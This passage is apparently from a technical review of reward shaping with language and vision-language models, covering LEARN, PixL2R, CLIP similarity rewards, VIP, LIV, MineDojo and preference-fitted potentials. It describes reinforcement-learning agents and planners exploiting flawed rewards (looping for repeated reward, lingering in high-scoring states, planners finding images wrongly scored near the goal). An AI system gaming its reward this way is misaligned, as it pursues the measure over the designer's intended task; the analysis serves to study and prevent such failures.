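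Misra and colleagues added two shaping terms. The potential in the first is minus the distance to the goal, measured in block widths. The potential in the second is 1 for an action if the agent is within one block width of a state in a demonstration and the action matches the one taken there, and −0.02 otherwise. The agent receives the change in this second potential since the previous step, which is a form of look-back advice. The program computes both potentials from the goal and demonstration that belong to the instruction, not from its wording, so every training instruction needs a known solution.

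The agent learned to maximise only the immediate reward at each step, because this takes far fewer examples than maximising the return. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover such an agent. The shaping rewards cancel only when summed over many steps, and an agent that ignores later rewards never counts the deductions. For this agent the first term is an ordinary bonus for moving closer, which can trap it behind an obstacle. The second term helps there, because the demonstrations go around obstacles.

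With both shaping terms, the agent finished 3.60 block widths from the goal on average. The error was 4.33 without the distance term, 3.74 without the demonstration term, and 4.65 for a network that only imitated demonstrations. Stopping immediately gave an error of 5.95. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that learns from the total reward of each episode, was the method closest to the theorem's assumptions. With the same two shaping terms, it had an error of 5.57, barely better than stopping immediately, probably because it needs more data than the roughly 12,000 training instructions provided.

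Misra and colleagues also tried minus the distance as the only reward, and the error rose to 8.36. This is probably in part because an agent six block widths from the goal then gets about −6 for every action, while the rewards for a good move and a bad one differ by at most a block width. Rewarding the change in distance instead removes the large part common to all actions, which makes learning easier even where the theorem doesn't apply. But this test also dropped the penalty for stopping in the wrong place, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

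### LEARN: comparing action counts with a sentence

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) replaced the known solution with a trained network called the LanguagE-Action Reward Network (LEARN). They worked with *Montezuma's Revenge* and trained the network on three-second clips of people playing the game, each described in one sentence by a crowd worker.

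The program first reduces a clip to an action-frequency vector, which lists the fraction of steps on which the player took each possible action. If a player moved right on six of ten steps, jumped on three and did nothing on one, the entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with zeros for all other actions. A classifier then takes the vector and a sentence and estimates the probabilities that the two are RELATED (p_R) or UNRELATED (p_U).

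When an agent later trains on a new task, the program computes the vector at every step from the agent's past actions, passes it to the classifier together with the task's instruction, and sets

Φ = p_R − p_U.

The two probabilities sum to 1, so Φ lies between −1 (certainly unrelated) and 1 (certainly related).

This potential depends on the agent's past actions, not on what is on the screen, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Goyal and colleagues prove invariance for a larger state that also contains the number of times the agent has taken each action. Action frequencies alone would not be enough, because the effect of one more action on them depends on how many came before. If an agent has moved left half the time, another step left raises that frequency to 0.67 after 2 steps but only to 0.502 after 200. The counts determine the next frequency vector, so Φ is an ordinary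 function of the larger state and cancels as usual. The counts affect neither the game nor the base reward, so a policy that was optimal without them stays optimal.

An agent that sees only the screen still has a harder learning problem, because the shaped value of a situation is its original value minus Φ, and Φ depends on counts that the agent can't see. If the agent reaches the same screen once with Φ = 0.8 and once with Φ = −0.2, the two shaped values differ by 1, which is as much as the reward for completing the task, and its value estimate can only settle between them.

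With a score this crude, it matters a great deal that the score is used as a potential and not directly as a reward. Suppose the instruction is to go right, and the agent keeps pushing right against a wall. If the program gave a reward of 0.8 on every step, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 would be 80, while completing the task would give at most 1. When the score is used as a potential, the pushing gains nothing overall.

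The vector has other weaknesses that the potential form can't fix. It discards the order of actions, so going left and then right gives the same vector as going right and then left. Each new action also changes the vector less as an episode goes on. A frequency can shift by up to 0.09 after 10 steps but by at most 0.005 after 200, so late in a long episode the classifier can hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones.

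The paper does not mention setting Φ to zero at the end of an episode. If Φ kept its usual value there, an episode that failed early with the right mix of actions could earn a higher return than one that succeeded late, as with the wrong drawer.

Such a trap evidently did not determine the overall results in the experiments. Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks within *Montezuma's Revenge*, each with a reward only for success, and trained every agent for 500,000 steps. Agents with language rewards completed 1,529 successful episodes on average, compared with 903 with the base reward alone. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, significantly slower on one, and not significantly different on three. The slower task doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover learning speed. The 903 successes without language rewards also indicate that ordinary random exploration could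 solve many of these tasks.

### PixL2R: comparing video with a sentence

Action counts help little when a robot has to push a green button, because the right movements depend on where the button is. LEARN also needs a fixed list of actions, but a robot arm moves continuously. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) removed both restrictions by comparing the description with camera images. Its network processes frames from three viewpoints, combines them into a summary of the attempt so far, and scores how well the attempt matches the description.

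They used Meta-World, a simulated robot arm with everyday objects such as a faucet, a window and a coffee machine. The data covered 13 tasks, each with 100 arrangements of objects and one video of the robot succeeding per arrangement, along with 520 descriptions from crowd workers. They made unrelated pairs by combining a video with the description of a task for a different object in the same scene, if there was one. With random pairs, the network could have learned to check only whether the described object was visible, not whether the robot was using it.

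The network has to score unfinished attempts during reinforcement learning, so Goyal and colleagues trained it on videos cut short at random points. They compared two training settings.

In the classification setting, the network labels each pair RELATED or UNRELATED, and Φ is again p_R − p_U. But in the first few frames the arm could be heading for any object, and forcing the network to classify these frames increased its errors on complete videos.

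In the regression setting, the network sees the first l frames of a video with L frames and is trained to predict l/L if the description fits and −l/L if it doesn't. For example, the target is 0.25 for the first quarter of a correct video and −1 for a complete video of the wrong task. The prediction is used as Φ, so the potential is an estimate of progress that is close to zero at the start, when the network has little evidence.

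Both potentials depend on all frames so far, which the extension to histories covers. Goyal and colleagues cite Grześ for the invariance result but don't mention setting the final potential to zero. Leaving it nonzero could matter more here than in LEARN, because the regression targets are largest at the end of a complete attempt. It could add a bonus nearly as large as the goal reward for endings that look right, and some of the measured benefit might then come from that bonus.

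The tests used only the 16 of 39 new arrangements in which Meta-World's hand-written reward for intermediate progress clearly beat a reward for success alone. Adding the regression potential to the success reward produced significantly more successes (p = 0.007). This combination also improved on the hand-written reward. The table gives the average number of successful episodes in 500,000 steps. All variants except the one marked classification use regression.

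| Reward | Successful episodes | p-value against hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written only | 79.4 | – |
| With PixL2R, regression | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| With PixL2R, classification | 102.0 | 0.64 |
| With PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| With PixL2R, word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| With PixL2R, frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| With PixL2R, one camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |

An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so every run contained at least 1,000 episodes. The main version succeeded in fewer than 13% of them. The last frame alone worked about as well as the whole video, so in these tasks a designer could use a potential that depends only on the current images, without extending it to histories.

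Ignoring word order did no harm either, because the descriptions were as simple as "turn on the faucet". But a network that ignores word order can't distinguish putting a cup on a plate from putting a plate on a cup. The training videos also all showed a robot succeeding at some task. None showed an arm hovering over a button without pressing it, for example, so the network's scores for failed attempts are extrapolations.

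### How partial matches slow learning

*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) argues that rewarding such near misses is a general weakness of language-based shaping. The paper treats an instruction as a set of constraints on the agent's actions, the states it visits and their order. Even "cut down the tree" contains two constraints, an action and an object, and an agent that cuts down something else satisfies one of them. A trained network gives similar scores to similar inputs, so it usually scores this behaviour somewhat lower than the correct behaviour, but well above zero. No threshold reliably separates a partial match from a full match that the network has underrated.

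Their argument about learning speed divides policies into those that reach the goal, those that match the instruction partly and never reach it, and the rest, which earn nothing. Let P_G and P_L be the probabilities that the agent's current policy belongs to the first or the second group, and let R_G and R_L be the average returns of these groups. The agent's value estimate approaches P_G R_G + P_L R_L, which Huang and colleagues rewrite as

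c R_L + (R_G − R_L) P_G,

where c = P_G + P_L, which they treat as constant. In their reading, the second term pulls the policy towards the goal and the first pulls it away. Raising the reward for partial matches weakens the second and strengthens the first. As long as R_G exceeds R_L, they conclude, the agent still learns to reach the goal, but more slowly.

The algebra doesn't fully support this claim. Both terms multiply the same gradient of the policy, so the formula doesn't separate a helpful direction from a harmful one. The concern is still reasonable. Suppose that, early in training, the agent reaches the goal in 0.1% of episodes, for a return of 2, and partly matches the instruction in 10%, for a return of 0.5. Partial matches then contribute 0.05 to the average return and successes only 0.002, so the agent learns mostly from the wrong behaviour.

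This argument does not apply to a potential whose final value is zero. Such a potential adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every episode from a given start, so R_G and R_L differ only in base reward. Partial matches could still mislead an algorithm that updates its value estimates after each step, as any inaccurate initial estimate would.

To test the effect separately from the quality of any particular network, Huang and colleagues simulated the scoring with a program that had access to the correct trajectories for each sentence. It paid rewards under one of three rules:

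- Rule 1 pays 1.0 for a full match with a sentence, in the right order.
- Rule 2 also pays 0.5 for a partial match, but still requires the sentences in order.
- Rule 3 pays the same amounts in any order.

They also trained a real classifier on the clips from the LEARN project. Its best variant was wrong in a third of the matches it reported.

The agents played three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with instructions from game forums. They learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. Most also used RND (random network distillation), which adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Each agent had ten runs of 20 million frames per room. The scores below are higher for agents that succeeded earlier and more often, and the last column gives the percentage of runs with any success.

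| Agent | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Mean | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| PPO, rule 1 | – | 0.287 | – | – | 100% |
| PPO and RND | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO and RND, rule 1 | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO and RND, rule 2 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO and RND, rule 3 | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 16.7% |
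| PPO and RND, trained classifier | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |

PPO alone never solved any room, but with accurate language rewards it solved room A2 in every run. The same rewards brought only a small average gain over an agent that already explores well, and rewards for partial matches reduced the mean score by two thirds. Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier successes of language rewards owed much to weak comparison agents. This is a fair objection to the LEARN results, since the comparison agents there had no exploration bonus, but it doesn't show that LEARN's rewards would have hurt a stronger agent on LEARN's easier tasks.

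Room A2 also shows that instructions can hinder learning. Even with rule 1, the agent learned slightly more slowly than with RND alone. The instructions told it to climb down a ladder, while the agent without instructions had found that it could jump off a cliff. Under rule 3, the agent kept trying to follow the last instruction, which was to leave through a door near the starting point, although it first needed a key from the far side of the room.

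### Were these rewards potentials?

Huang and colleagues describe language rewards as potential-based. In their proof, the potential is a constant α times the number of the agent's current subgoal, and the reward has the form of look-back advice. An agent that stays at subgoal k then receives αk(1 − 1/γ) per step, which is slightly negative, and one that falls back to an earlier subgoal receives a large negative reward. The experiments did not include these deductions. The simulated rules gave fixed rewards of 1.0 or 0.5, and the program clipped all language rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so an agent that received 0.5 for a partial match kept it. Huang and colleagues call the rewards "approximately" potential-based in the proof, but the guarantee depends on the deductions that the experiments left out.

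The results therefore measure the damage from bonuses, but they don't establish that the bonuses only slowed learning. Huang and colleagues point out that a full match always accumulates more reward than a partial one, so the agent should eventually learn the right behaviour. If they mean the undiscounted sum, this doesn't follow for an agent with γ = 0.99, for which a reward of 0.5 ten steps away is worth 0.45 and a reward of 1 a hundred steps away is worth only 0.37. In some of the failed runs, the agent may have learned a policy that was optimal for the rewards it received.

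If the same scores had been used as a potential, the door in room A2 would not have trapped the agent permanently, because later deductions would have cancelled the reward for reaching it. The agent might still have wasted many episodes there before its value estimates reflected those deductions. The tested rewards were not true potentials, so it remains unknown how long this delay would last and whether it alone could use up 20 million frames.

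### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, repeated the comparison using pretrained models that score how well images or video match text. They tested agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid and the two-dimensional survival game Crafter. Language rewards again did worse than DEIR, an exploration bonus for novel observations. In Minigrid, DEIR scored 55.5, PPO alone 24.9 and a single-frame version of PixL2R 12.4. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the scoring model rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

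They describe the earlier methods as giving a reward whenever the score exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum total. This reward is also a bonus, so the poor result for "PixL2R" applies to its way of scoring images, not to the potential-based reward of the 2020 paper.

They then simulated the two kinds of error separately. One program failed to reward a share of the subgoals the agent reached. Another rewarded every real subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at some wrong locations. The wrong rewards (false positives) reduced the final score more than the missing ones (false negatives).

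The remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the score exceeds a high threshold based on known correct matches. The agent therefore can't collect it repeatedly, but a reward given by mistake is not withdrawn. From this reward of 1, BiMI subtracts the share of recent steps on which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 30%, the agent gets 0.7. Combined with DEIR and the PixL2R scores, BiMI reached 0.267 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone. In Minigrid the difference was small (57.7 against 55.5), and in Crafter the combination was far worse than DEIR alone (11.0 against 19.7).

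The advice to prefer missing rewards over wrong ones doesn't carry over to potentials. An agent that misses a bonus for a correct step still gets the base reward, but it loses reward if a potential wrongly drops at that step. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0 just as the agent picks up the key, the shaping reward for that step is −0.6, and the agent may learn to avoid the key. A wrongly high score is easier to correct through experience, just as an optimistic starting value is. A strict threshold that makes a bonus safer could therefore make a potential worse. This reasoning comes from learners with tables of Q-values, and none of these experiments tested whether it also holds for neural networks.

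## Image–text similarity as reward and as potential

To train LEARN and PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues had to collect clips and descriptions from the same game or robot that the agent would later use. From 2022 onwards, many researchers skipped this step by using a model that already connects images with text, usually CLIP, to measure how similar the camera image is to a description of the goal. Most used this similarity score directly as the reward. A few used the change in the score instead, which resembles potential-based shaping but differs from it in important ways.

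### From an image and a sentence to a number

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on batches of captioned images, using a method called contrastive training. It adjusts the networks so that each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

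The similarity score of an image embedding f and a text embedding g is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(f, g) = f · g / (‖f‖ ‖g‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the text ℓ stays fixed and the image shows everything relevant about the state, each state has one score. The score is then a language-conditioned potential Φ(s, ℓ), and the 1999 theorem covers it however poor it is.

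Image–text similarity may well be a poor measure of progress. Contrastive training only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones in the batch. It doesn't require the score to rise steadily while a robot opens a drawer, or a half-open drawer to score lower than an open one.

### Similarity as the only reward

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the cosine similarity as the entire reward. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up poses from prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each pose, they selected the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward across four runs, and one of them watched 100 of its episodes. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps.

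| Pose | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

They suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg impossible, and that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. All eight tasks consist of holding a pose, so the designer wants to reward the agent at every step for looking right. The same reward would cause trouble in a task that the agent has to finish.

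The results depended heavily on how the scene looked and on the size of the CLIP model. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with both more realistic colours and a better camera position. The robot learned to kneel with the largest public version of CLIP, but not with any of three smaller versions. The agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so the jump from 0% to 100% success would have been hard to predict from that agreement.

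Much of an image's embedding, such as the colour of the floor, has nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce its influence with a second prompt, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). They scale the embeddings of the image (s), the goal (g) and the baseline (b) to length 1. The reward is then

R = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, and α lies between 0 and 1. If x is the distance from proj(s) to g, and d is the distance from s to the line, this equals

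R = 1 − ½[x² + (1 − α)²d²].

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 0.5, squared deviations from the line count a quarter as much, and with α = 1 they don't count. Rocamonde and colleagues call the method goal-baseline regularisation. They usually keep α below 1 because the line may not capture everything relevant. For kneeling, the regularisation brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with small models. The success rates in the table come from plain similarity.

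Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned similarity into a yes-or-no judgement. Their program compares the image with the current goal and with other possible goals, and computes

p = exp(f · g / τ) / Σ exp(f · g′ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the goals g′ and a small τ exaggerates differences. For example, with τ = 0.01 and similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24 for three goals, the first gets a probability of 0.94. If a darker image lowers all three similarities by 0.1, the probability stays the same. When p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

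The agents learned to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The true success rate rose with the CLIP reward during training but stayed lower. Increasing the model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Prompts that described the final screen worked better than prompts such as "Open" followed by the app's name. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

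Ending the episode at the first reward stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, even without a potential. But a false positive also ends the episode and gives the agent the full reward. If the model mistakes the wrong drawer two steps away for the right one ten steps away, then with γ = 0.9, opening the wrong drawer gives a return of 0.9, while opening the right one gives 0.387.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores whole videos. The reward is zero until the last step of a 128-step episode. Then a network trained on videos of people doing everyday activities processes 32 frames, and the agent receives the scalar product of the video's embedding and the task description's. On three Meta-World tasks described in words, agents trained this way got more than twice the true reward of agents trained with two standard imitation methods. On harder tasks, such as opening a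 faucet, the robot sometimes approached the object but didn't finish. Scoring only the last image with CLIP gave no useful signal. Sontakke and colleagues also selected the best version of each agent by its true reward, which a designer who needs this method wouldn't have.

### A potential alone defines no task

None of these three methods is potential-based, and replacing their rewards with differences between successive scores would not fix them, because they have no base reward. Suppose the only reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. Every policy then has the return −Φ(s₀), whether the humanoid kneels, falls over or never moves. This follows from the theorem, because every policy is optimal when the base reward is always zero, and shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. An agent might still favor actions that raise the score early in training, while its value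 estimates are wrong, but accurate estimates would give it no reason to prefer one policy over another.

The EPIC distance, which Rocamonde and colleagues use to compare reward functions, leads to the same conclusion. It removes from each reward whatever a potential could have contributed, then measures how strongly the remainders correlate. A similarity score used directly as the reward loses only its average in the removal step. A reward that consists only of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes zero on every transition, so nothing remains to compare with the true task's reward.

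If the designer keeps the usual potential at the end of the episode, the return becomes γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so the final score is the objective. This is equivalent to RoboCLIP's objective if Φ is the similarity between the task description and the video so far, and episodes have a fixed length n. The return is then γⁿ times the score of the complete video, minus a constant. RoboCLIP gives the score as a single reward at the end, so its return differs only by that constant. Spreading the reward over the episode may speed up learning, but the agent is still rewarded just as much for a video that scores highly for the wrong reason.

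When episodes vary in length, discounting also favours whichever high score is nearest, such as that of the wrong drawer.

### VIP and LIV: rewards from differences

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an embedding specifically to measure progress. The method, VIP, learns from videos of people doing everyday tasks. It treats the last frame of each clip as a goal and counts −1 for every earlier frame, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps left. The training makes the distance between two embeddings approximate this number. For an image o and a goal image g, the score is

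S(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

where φ is the embedding. If the score were exact, it would be the ideal potential Φ = V* for reaching the goal quickly.

The reward for moving from image o to image o′ is S(o′) − S(o), without the discount factor that the potential form requires. Ma and colleagues split it into two parts:

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)].

The bracket is a true potential-based term. It shapes the reward (1 − γ)S(o′), which is the raw score multiplied by a constant. The paper notes that the shaping term preserves the optimal policy, which is correct for an agent that discounts by γ and whose episodes never end. That policy is the optimal one for the raw score, so if the embedding puts a wrong image close to the goal, the difference reward has the same wrong optimum as the raw score.

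*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to goals given as text. It trains CLIP further on 90,000 video segments of people in kitchens, each with a short description. The paper also calls its difference reward "potential-based", again without the discount factor or a base reward. The score is the cosine similarity divided by 1 − γ, so the first part of the split is exactly the cosine similarity. In a long discounted task, LIV's reward therefore has the same optimal policies as using its cosine similarity as the reward at every step, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with CLIP.

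The difference reward gives the agent the full discounted value of staying at a higher similarity as soon as it gets there, and subtracts that value when it leaves. Suppose γ = 0.98 and a step raises the cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.3. LIV's formula gives 0.1/0.02 = 5 for that step and nothing while the agent stays there. Using the raw score as the reward would add 0.1 on every step from then on, which is also worth 5 after discounting.

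VIP and LIV also served as rewards for planning, where a program tries out many action sequences and executes those with the highest total reward. If the planner adds up undiscounted differences, the total is the final score minus the fixed initial one, so the planner maximizes only the end term. In a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, VIP solved about 30% of the tasks at first and 44% when the planner had more candidate sequences. Rival embeddings, which Ma and colleagues turned into rewards with the same difference formula, often did worse with more candidates. With several of them, the planner on average moved the robot further from the pose in the goal image. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because the stronger planner was better at finding images that the embedding wrongly placed near the goal.

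The tests of LIV also show how much performance depends on the score itself. The table gives the percentage of language-specified tasks that the planner solved with each embedding. Ma and colleagues used the difference formula for every embedding.

| Embedding | Simulated kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, trained further on robot data with CLIP's method | 3.2 | 30.7 |
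| CLIP, trained further on robot data with LIV's method | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, trained further on robot data | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Even LIV was almost useless in the kitchen without robot data from that environment. Most of the gain came from training the embeddings to represent progress in the environment where the planner used them.

### Where similarity scores fail

Later work was less favourable to similarity scores than the papers of 2023. Klissarov and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Müller and Kudenko, compared reward sources and found that rewards from embeddings matched the true objectives poorly. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured several of the reasons in Meta-World. They scored every step of a successful attempt to press a button, and the scores fluctuated strongly and often fell as the robot got closer. Images of five tasks from three camera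 positions clustered by camera position rather than by task. When they compared the five instructions with images of all five tasks, the scores hardly distinguished the correct pairs from the incorrect ones.

Sontakke and colleagues had found a much better match between similarity and true reward in Meta-World, where similarity to a task's own description tracked the reward better than similarity to other descriptions did. But they used a video model, whereas Zhou and colleagues examined CLIP on single images, an approach that had also failed in the RoboCLIP tests.

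Video models have their own weaknesses. In their 2024 study of reward noise, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered them so that the trajectory no longer fulfilled the instruction. They cut a two-part trajectory down to its first part, swapped the order of the parts, reversed the trajectory, or negated the instruction. The similarity often stayed high. An agent that has to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could thus get a high score for just picking up the tool.

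The effect of such errors depends on how the program uses the score. Suppose every image scores 0.25, success earns a base reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.99. If the program adds the raw score to the base reward, an agent that succeeds in 10 steps has a return of 3.3, while one that never finishes has a return of 25, so the agent learns to avoid success. With the exact potential form, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so finishing is better. The potential form also removes the effect of a fixed camera position that raises or lowers all scores equally. But if the camera moves with the agent, the agent can raise the score by changing its view.

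Differencing does not help when the wrong state has the highest score. Suppose the starting image scores 0.25, an arm hovering over the button 0.32, and a pressed button 0.29. With similarity as the only reward, hovering is the best policy, whether the reward is the raw score or the plain difference between scores. With a base reward of 1 for pressing the button and the exact potential form, pressing is the best policy, and the step that presses the button receives 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. But until the agent has pressed the button by chance, only the score guides it, and the score leads it to hover. How long this lasts depends on exploration.

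Differencing also makes fluctuations in the score harder to handle. If the score rises by 0.05 over 50 steps, the average rise is 0.001 per step. If each image's score also fluctuates independently by 0.01, the difference between two successive scores fluctuates by about 0.014, fourteen times the average rise. These fluctuations cancel over an episode if each image always gets the same score, but an algorithm that learns from single steps has to average them out.

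Zhou and colleagues improved the similarity score but did not take differences between successive states. They trained CLIP's image network on 500 images from several cameras to separate the scene from the viewpoint. They also divided each task into stages and extended the projection from goal-baseline regularisation to images, using a start image and a goal image for each stage. Small positive scores for irrelevant actions would otherwise add up, so a soft threshold suppresses scores no higher than those typical of the first 10,000 steps. On eight Meta-World tasks, this method had higher success rates than LIV and another similarity-based reward, and on several it matched or beat a hand-written reward.

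The final score is added directly to the sparse success reward, so an agent that stays in a high-scoring state still receives the score on every step. The threshold reduces the reward for staying in low-scoring states, but not for staying in a wrong state where the score peaks. Without the threshold, performance on one button-pressing task collapsed during training.

### Raw and differenced scores on the same task

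*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of raw and differenced similarity, using the video game Minecraft. The paper trained a version of CLIP on 640,000 Minecraft clips with matching speech. The model estimates the probability P that the agent's recent video matches the goal description rather than one of several wrong ones. When the reward was P itself, agents looking for a static object, such as a portal, could end up staring at it without moving closer. Rewarding the change in P since the previous step worked better for such objects.

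These tasks had no base reward, so by the identity from VIP, this change can't have altered which policy was best in a long discounted task. It probably made learning easier by removing the large part of the reward that was the same for all actions, as in the block-moving task.

The result was different for the animal tasks, which also had a reward for success. For these, Fan and colleagues compared the raw probability, the difference, and a thresholded version that rewards only the amount by which P exceeds random guessing. The table gives success rates in percent.

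| Task | Raw P | Change in P | Thresholded P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 8.6 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.8 | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |

Differencing did about as badly as the raw probability, and the threshold accounted for nearly all of the success. Fan and colleagues did not try differences of the thresholded score, so the table can't show whether differencing harms a cleaner signal. Moving animals may also make differences less useful, since P can drop when a cow walks out of view on its own. None of the three rewards was exactly potential-based, because even the difference omitted γ.

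*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) used the same Minecraft model with a different rule to discourage lingering. The agent gets a shaping reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. This reward is 0.005 times the amount by which the smoothed score exceeds 21, compared with a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item. The agent therefore soon stops getting rewards for staring at an object. But each new maximum is rewarded for its full excess over 21, not just for the increase over the previous maximum. An agent whose score rises from 21 to 31 in one jump gets 0.05, while one that reaches 31 in 100 small steps gets about 2.5, more than the reward for success. The agent also keeps the reward it collected on the way to a wrong peak, whereas a potential-based reward would subtract it as the score fell again.

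No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare raw similarity with its exact potential-based form on the same task, with a base reward, the right discount factor and zero potential at the end of each episode. Müller and Kudenko came closest. They used one type of learned score both directly and as a potential, but they fitted that score to a model's choices between pairs of images.

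## Potentials fitted to a model's comparisons of states

Similarity scores often fail to rise steadily as a task progresses. A more direct way to measure progress is to ask a model which of two states is closer to the goal. A single answer (a preference label) doesn't measure how far the agent still has to go. But a program can use thousands of these labels to fit a score for every state, and the score can then serve as a potential. Several groups have fitted scores this way since 2023, although the first used the score itself as the reward.

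### From comparisons to a score

The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of an agent's behaviour. A neural network assigns a score r(s) to each state s. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that the judge prefers state a to state b:

P(a ≻ b) = exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b)].

This probability depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). It is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of 1 and 88% for a lead of 2. Training adjusts the network to make the collected labels as probable as possible. If the judge prefers a in a share c of the comparisons between a and b, the best fit for this pair alone is

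r(a) − r(b) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

A fitted score therefore reflects how consistently the judge prefers a state, not how much closer that state is to the goal. If the judge always prefers both a half-open drawer and a fully open drawer to a closed one, these labels alone don't show that fully opening the drawer is the larger improvement. The labels also don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 5 to every score changes no probability.

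### Why fit a score at all?

A simpler program could skip the fitting and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the model rates the new state better than the old one, and −1 whenever it rates the new state worse. This fails if the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and can move between three states in single steps.

| State | Drawer open by | Gripper's distance from handle |
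|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| B | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| C | 3 cm | 10 cm |

Suppose also that the model compares states by how far the drawer is open only when they differ by at least 2 cm, and otherwise picks the state with the gripper closer to the handle. It then picks A over B and B over C because of the gripper, but C over A because of the drawer. A robot that repeats the loop from C to B to A and back to C receives a reward of 1 on every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 100, compared with 1 for completing the task.

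No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). If the three comparisons are equally frequent, the best fit gives all three states the same score, and the agent earns no reward for going around the loop. With any other scores, the differences around the loop add up to zero without discounting, so the agent gains no net reward from it. The exact potential form extends this protection to discounted returns.

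Fitting also reduces the harm from the model's bias towards the second of two images. If the program shows each pair in random order, the bias favours each image equally often, so it shrinks the differences between their scores instead of making almost every step look like progress.

Despite both benefits, an agent that receives the score itself on every step can still collect reward by staying in a high-scoring state.

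### Fitted scores as direct rewards

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) tested such a direct reward in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a new dungeon each game. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages. *Motif* fitted a score to the model's answers, ignored scores below a threshold, and divided the others by N³, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The total reward for a repeated message in one episode is therefore at most about 1.2 times its first reward, because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2. This limits the gain from loops, but the agent keeps a reward even if it led to no progress, whereas a potential would later subtract it.

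An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Klissarov and colleagues think this is partly because the language model favours events that tend to lead to progress later, such as an opening door, which makes its score resemble a value function. A good potential should also resemble a value function.

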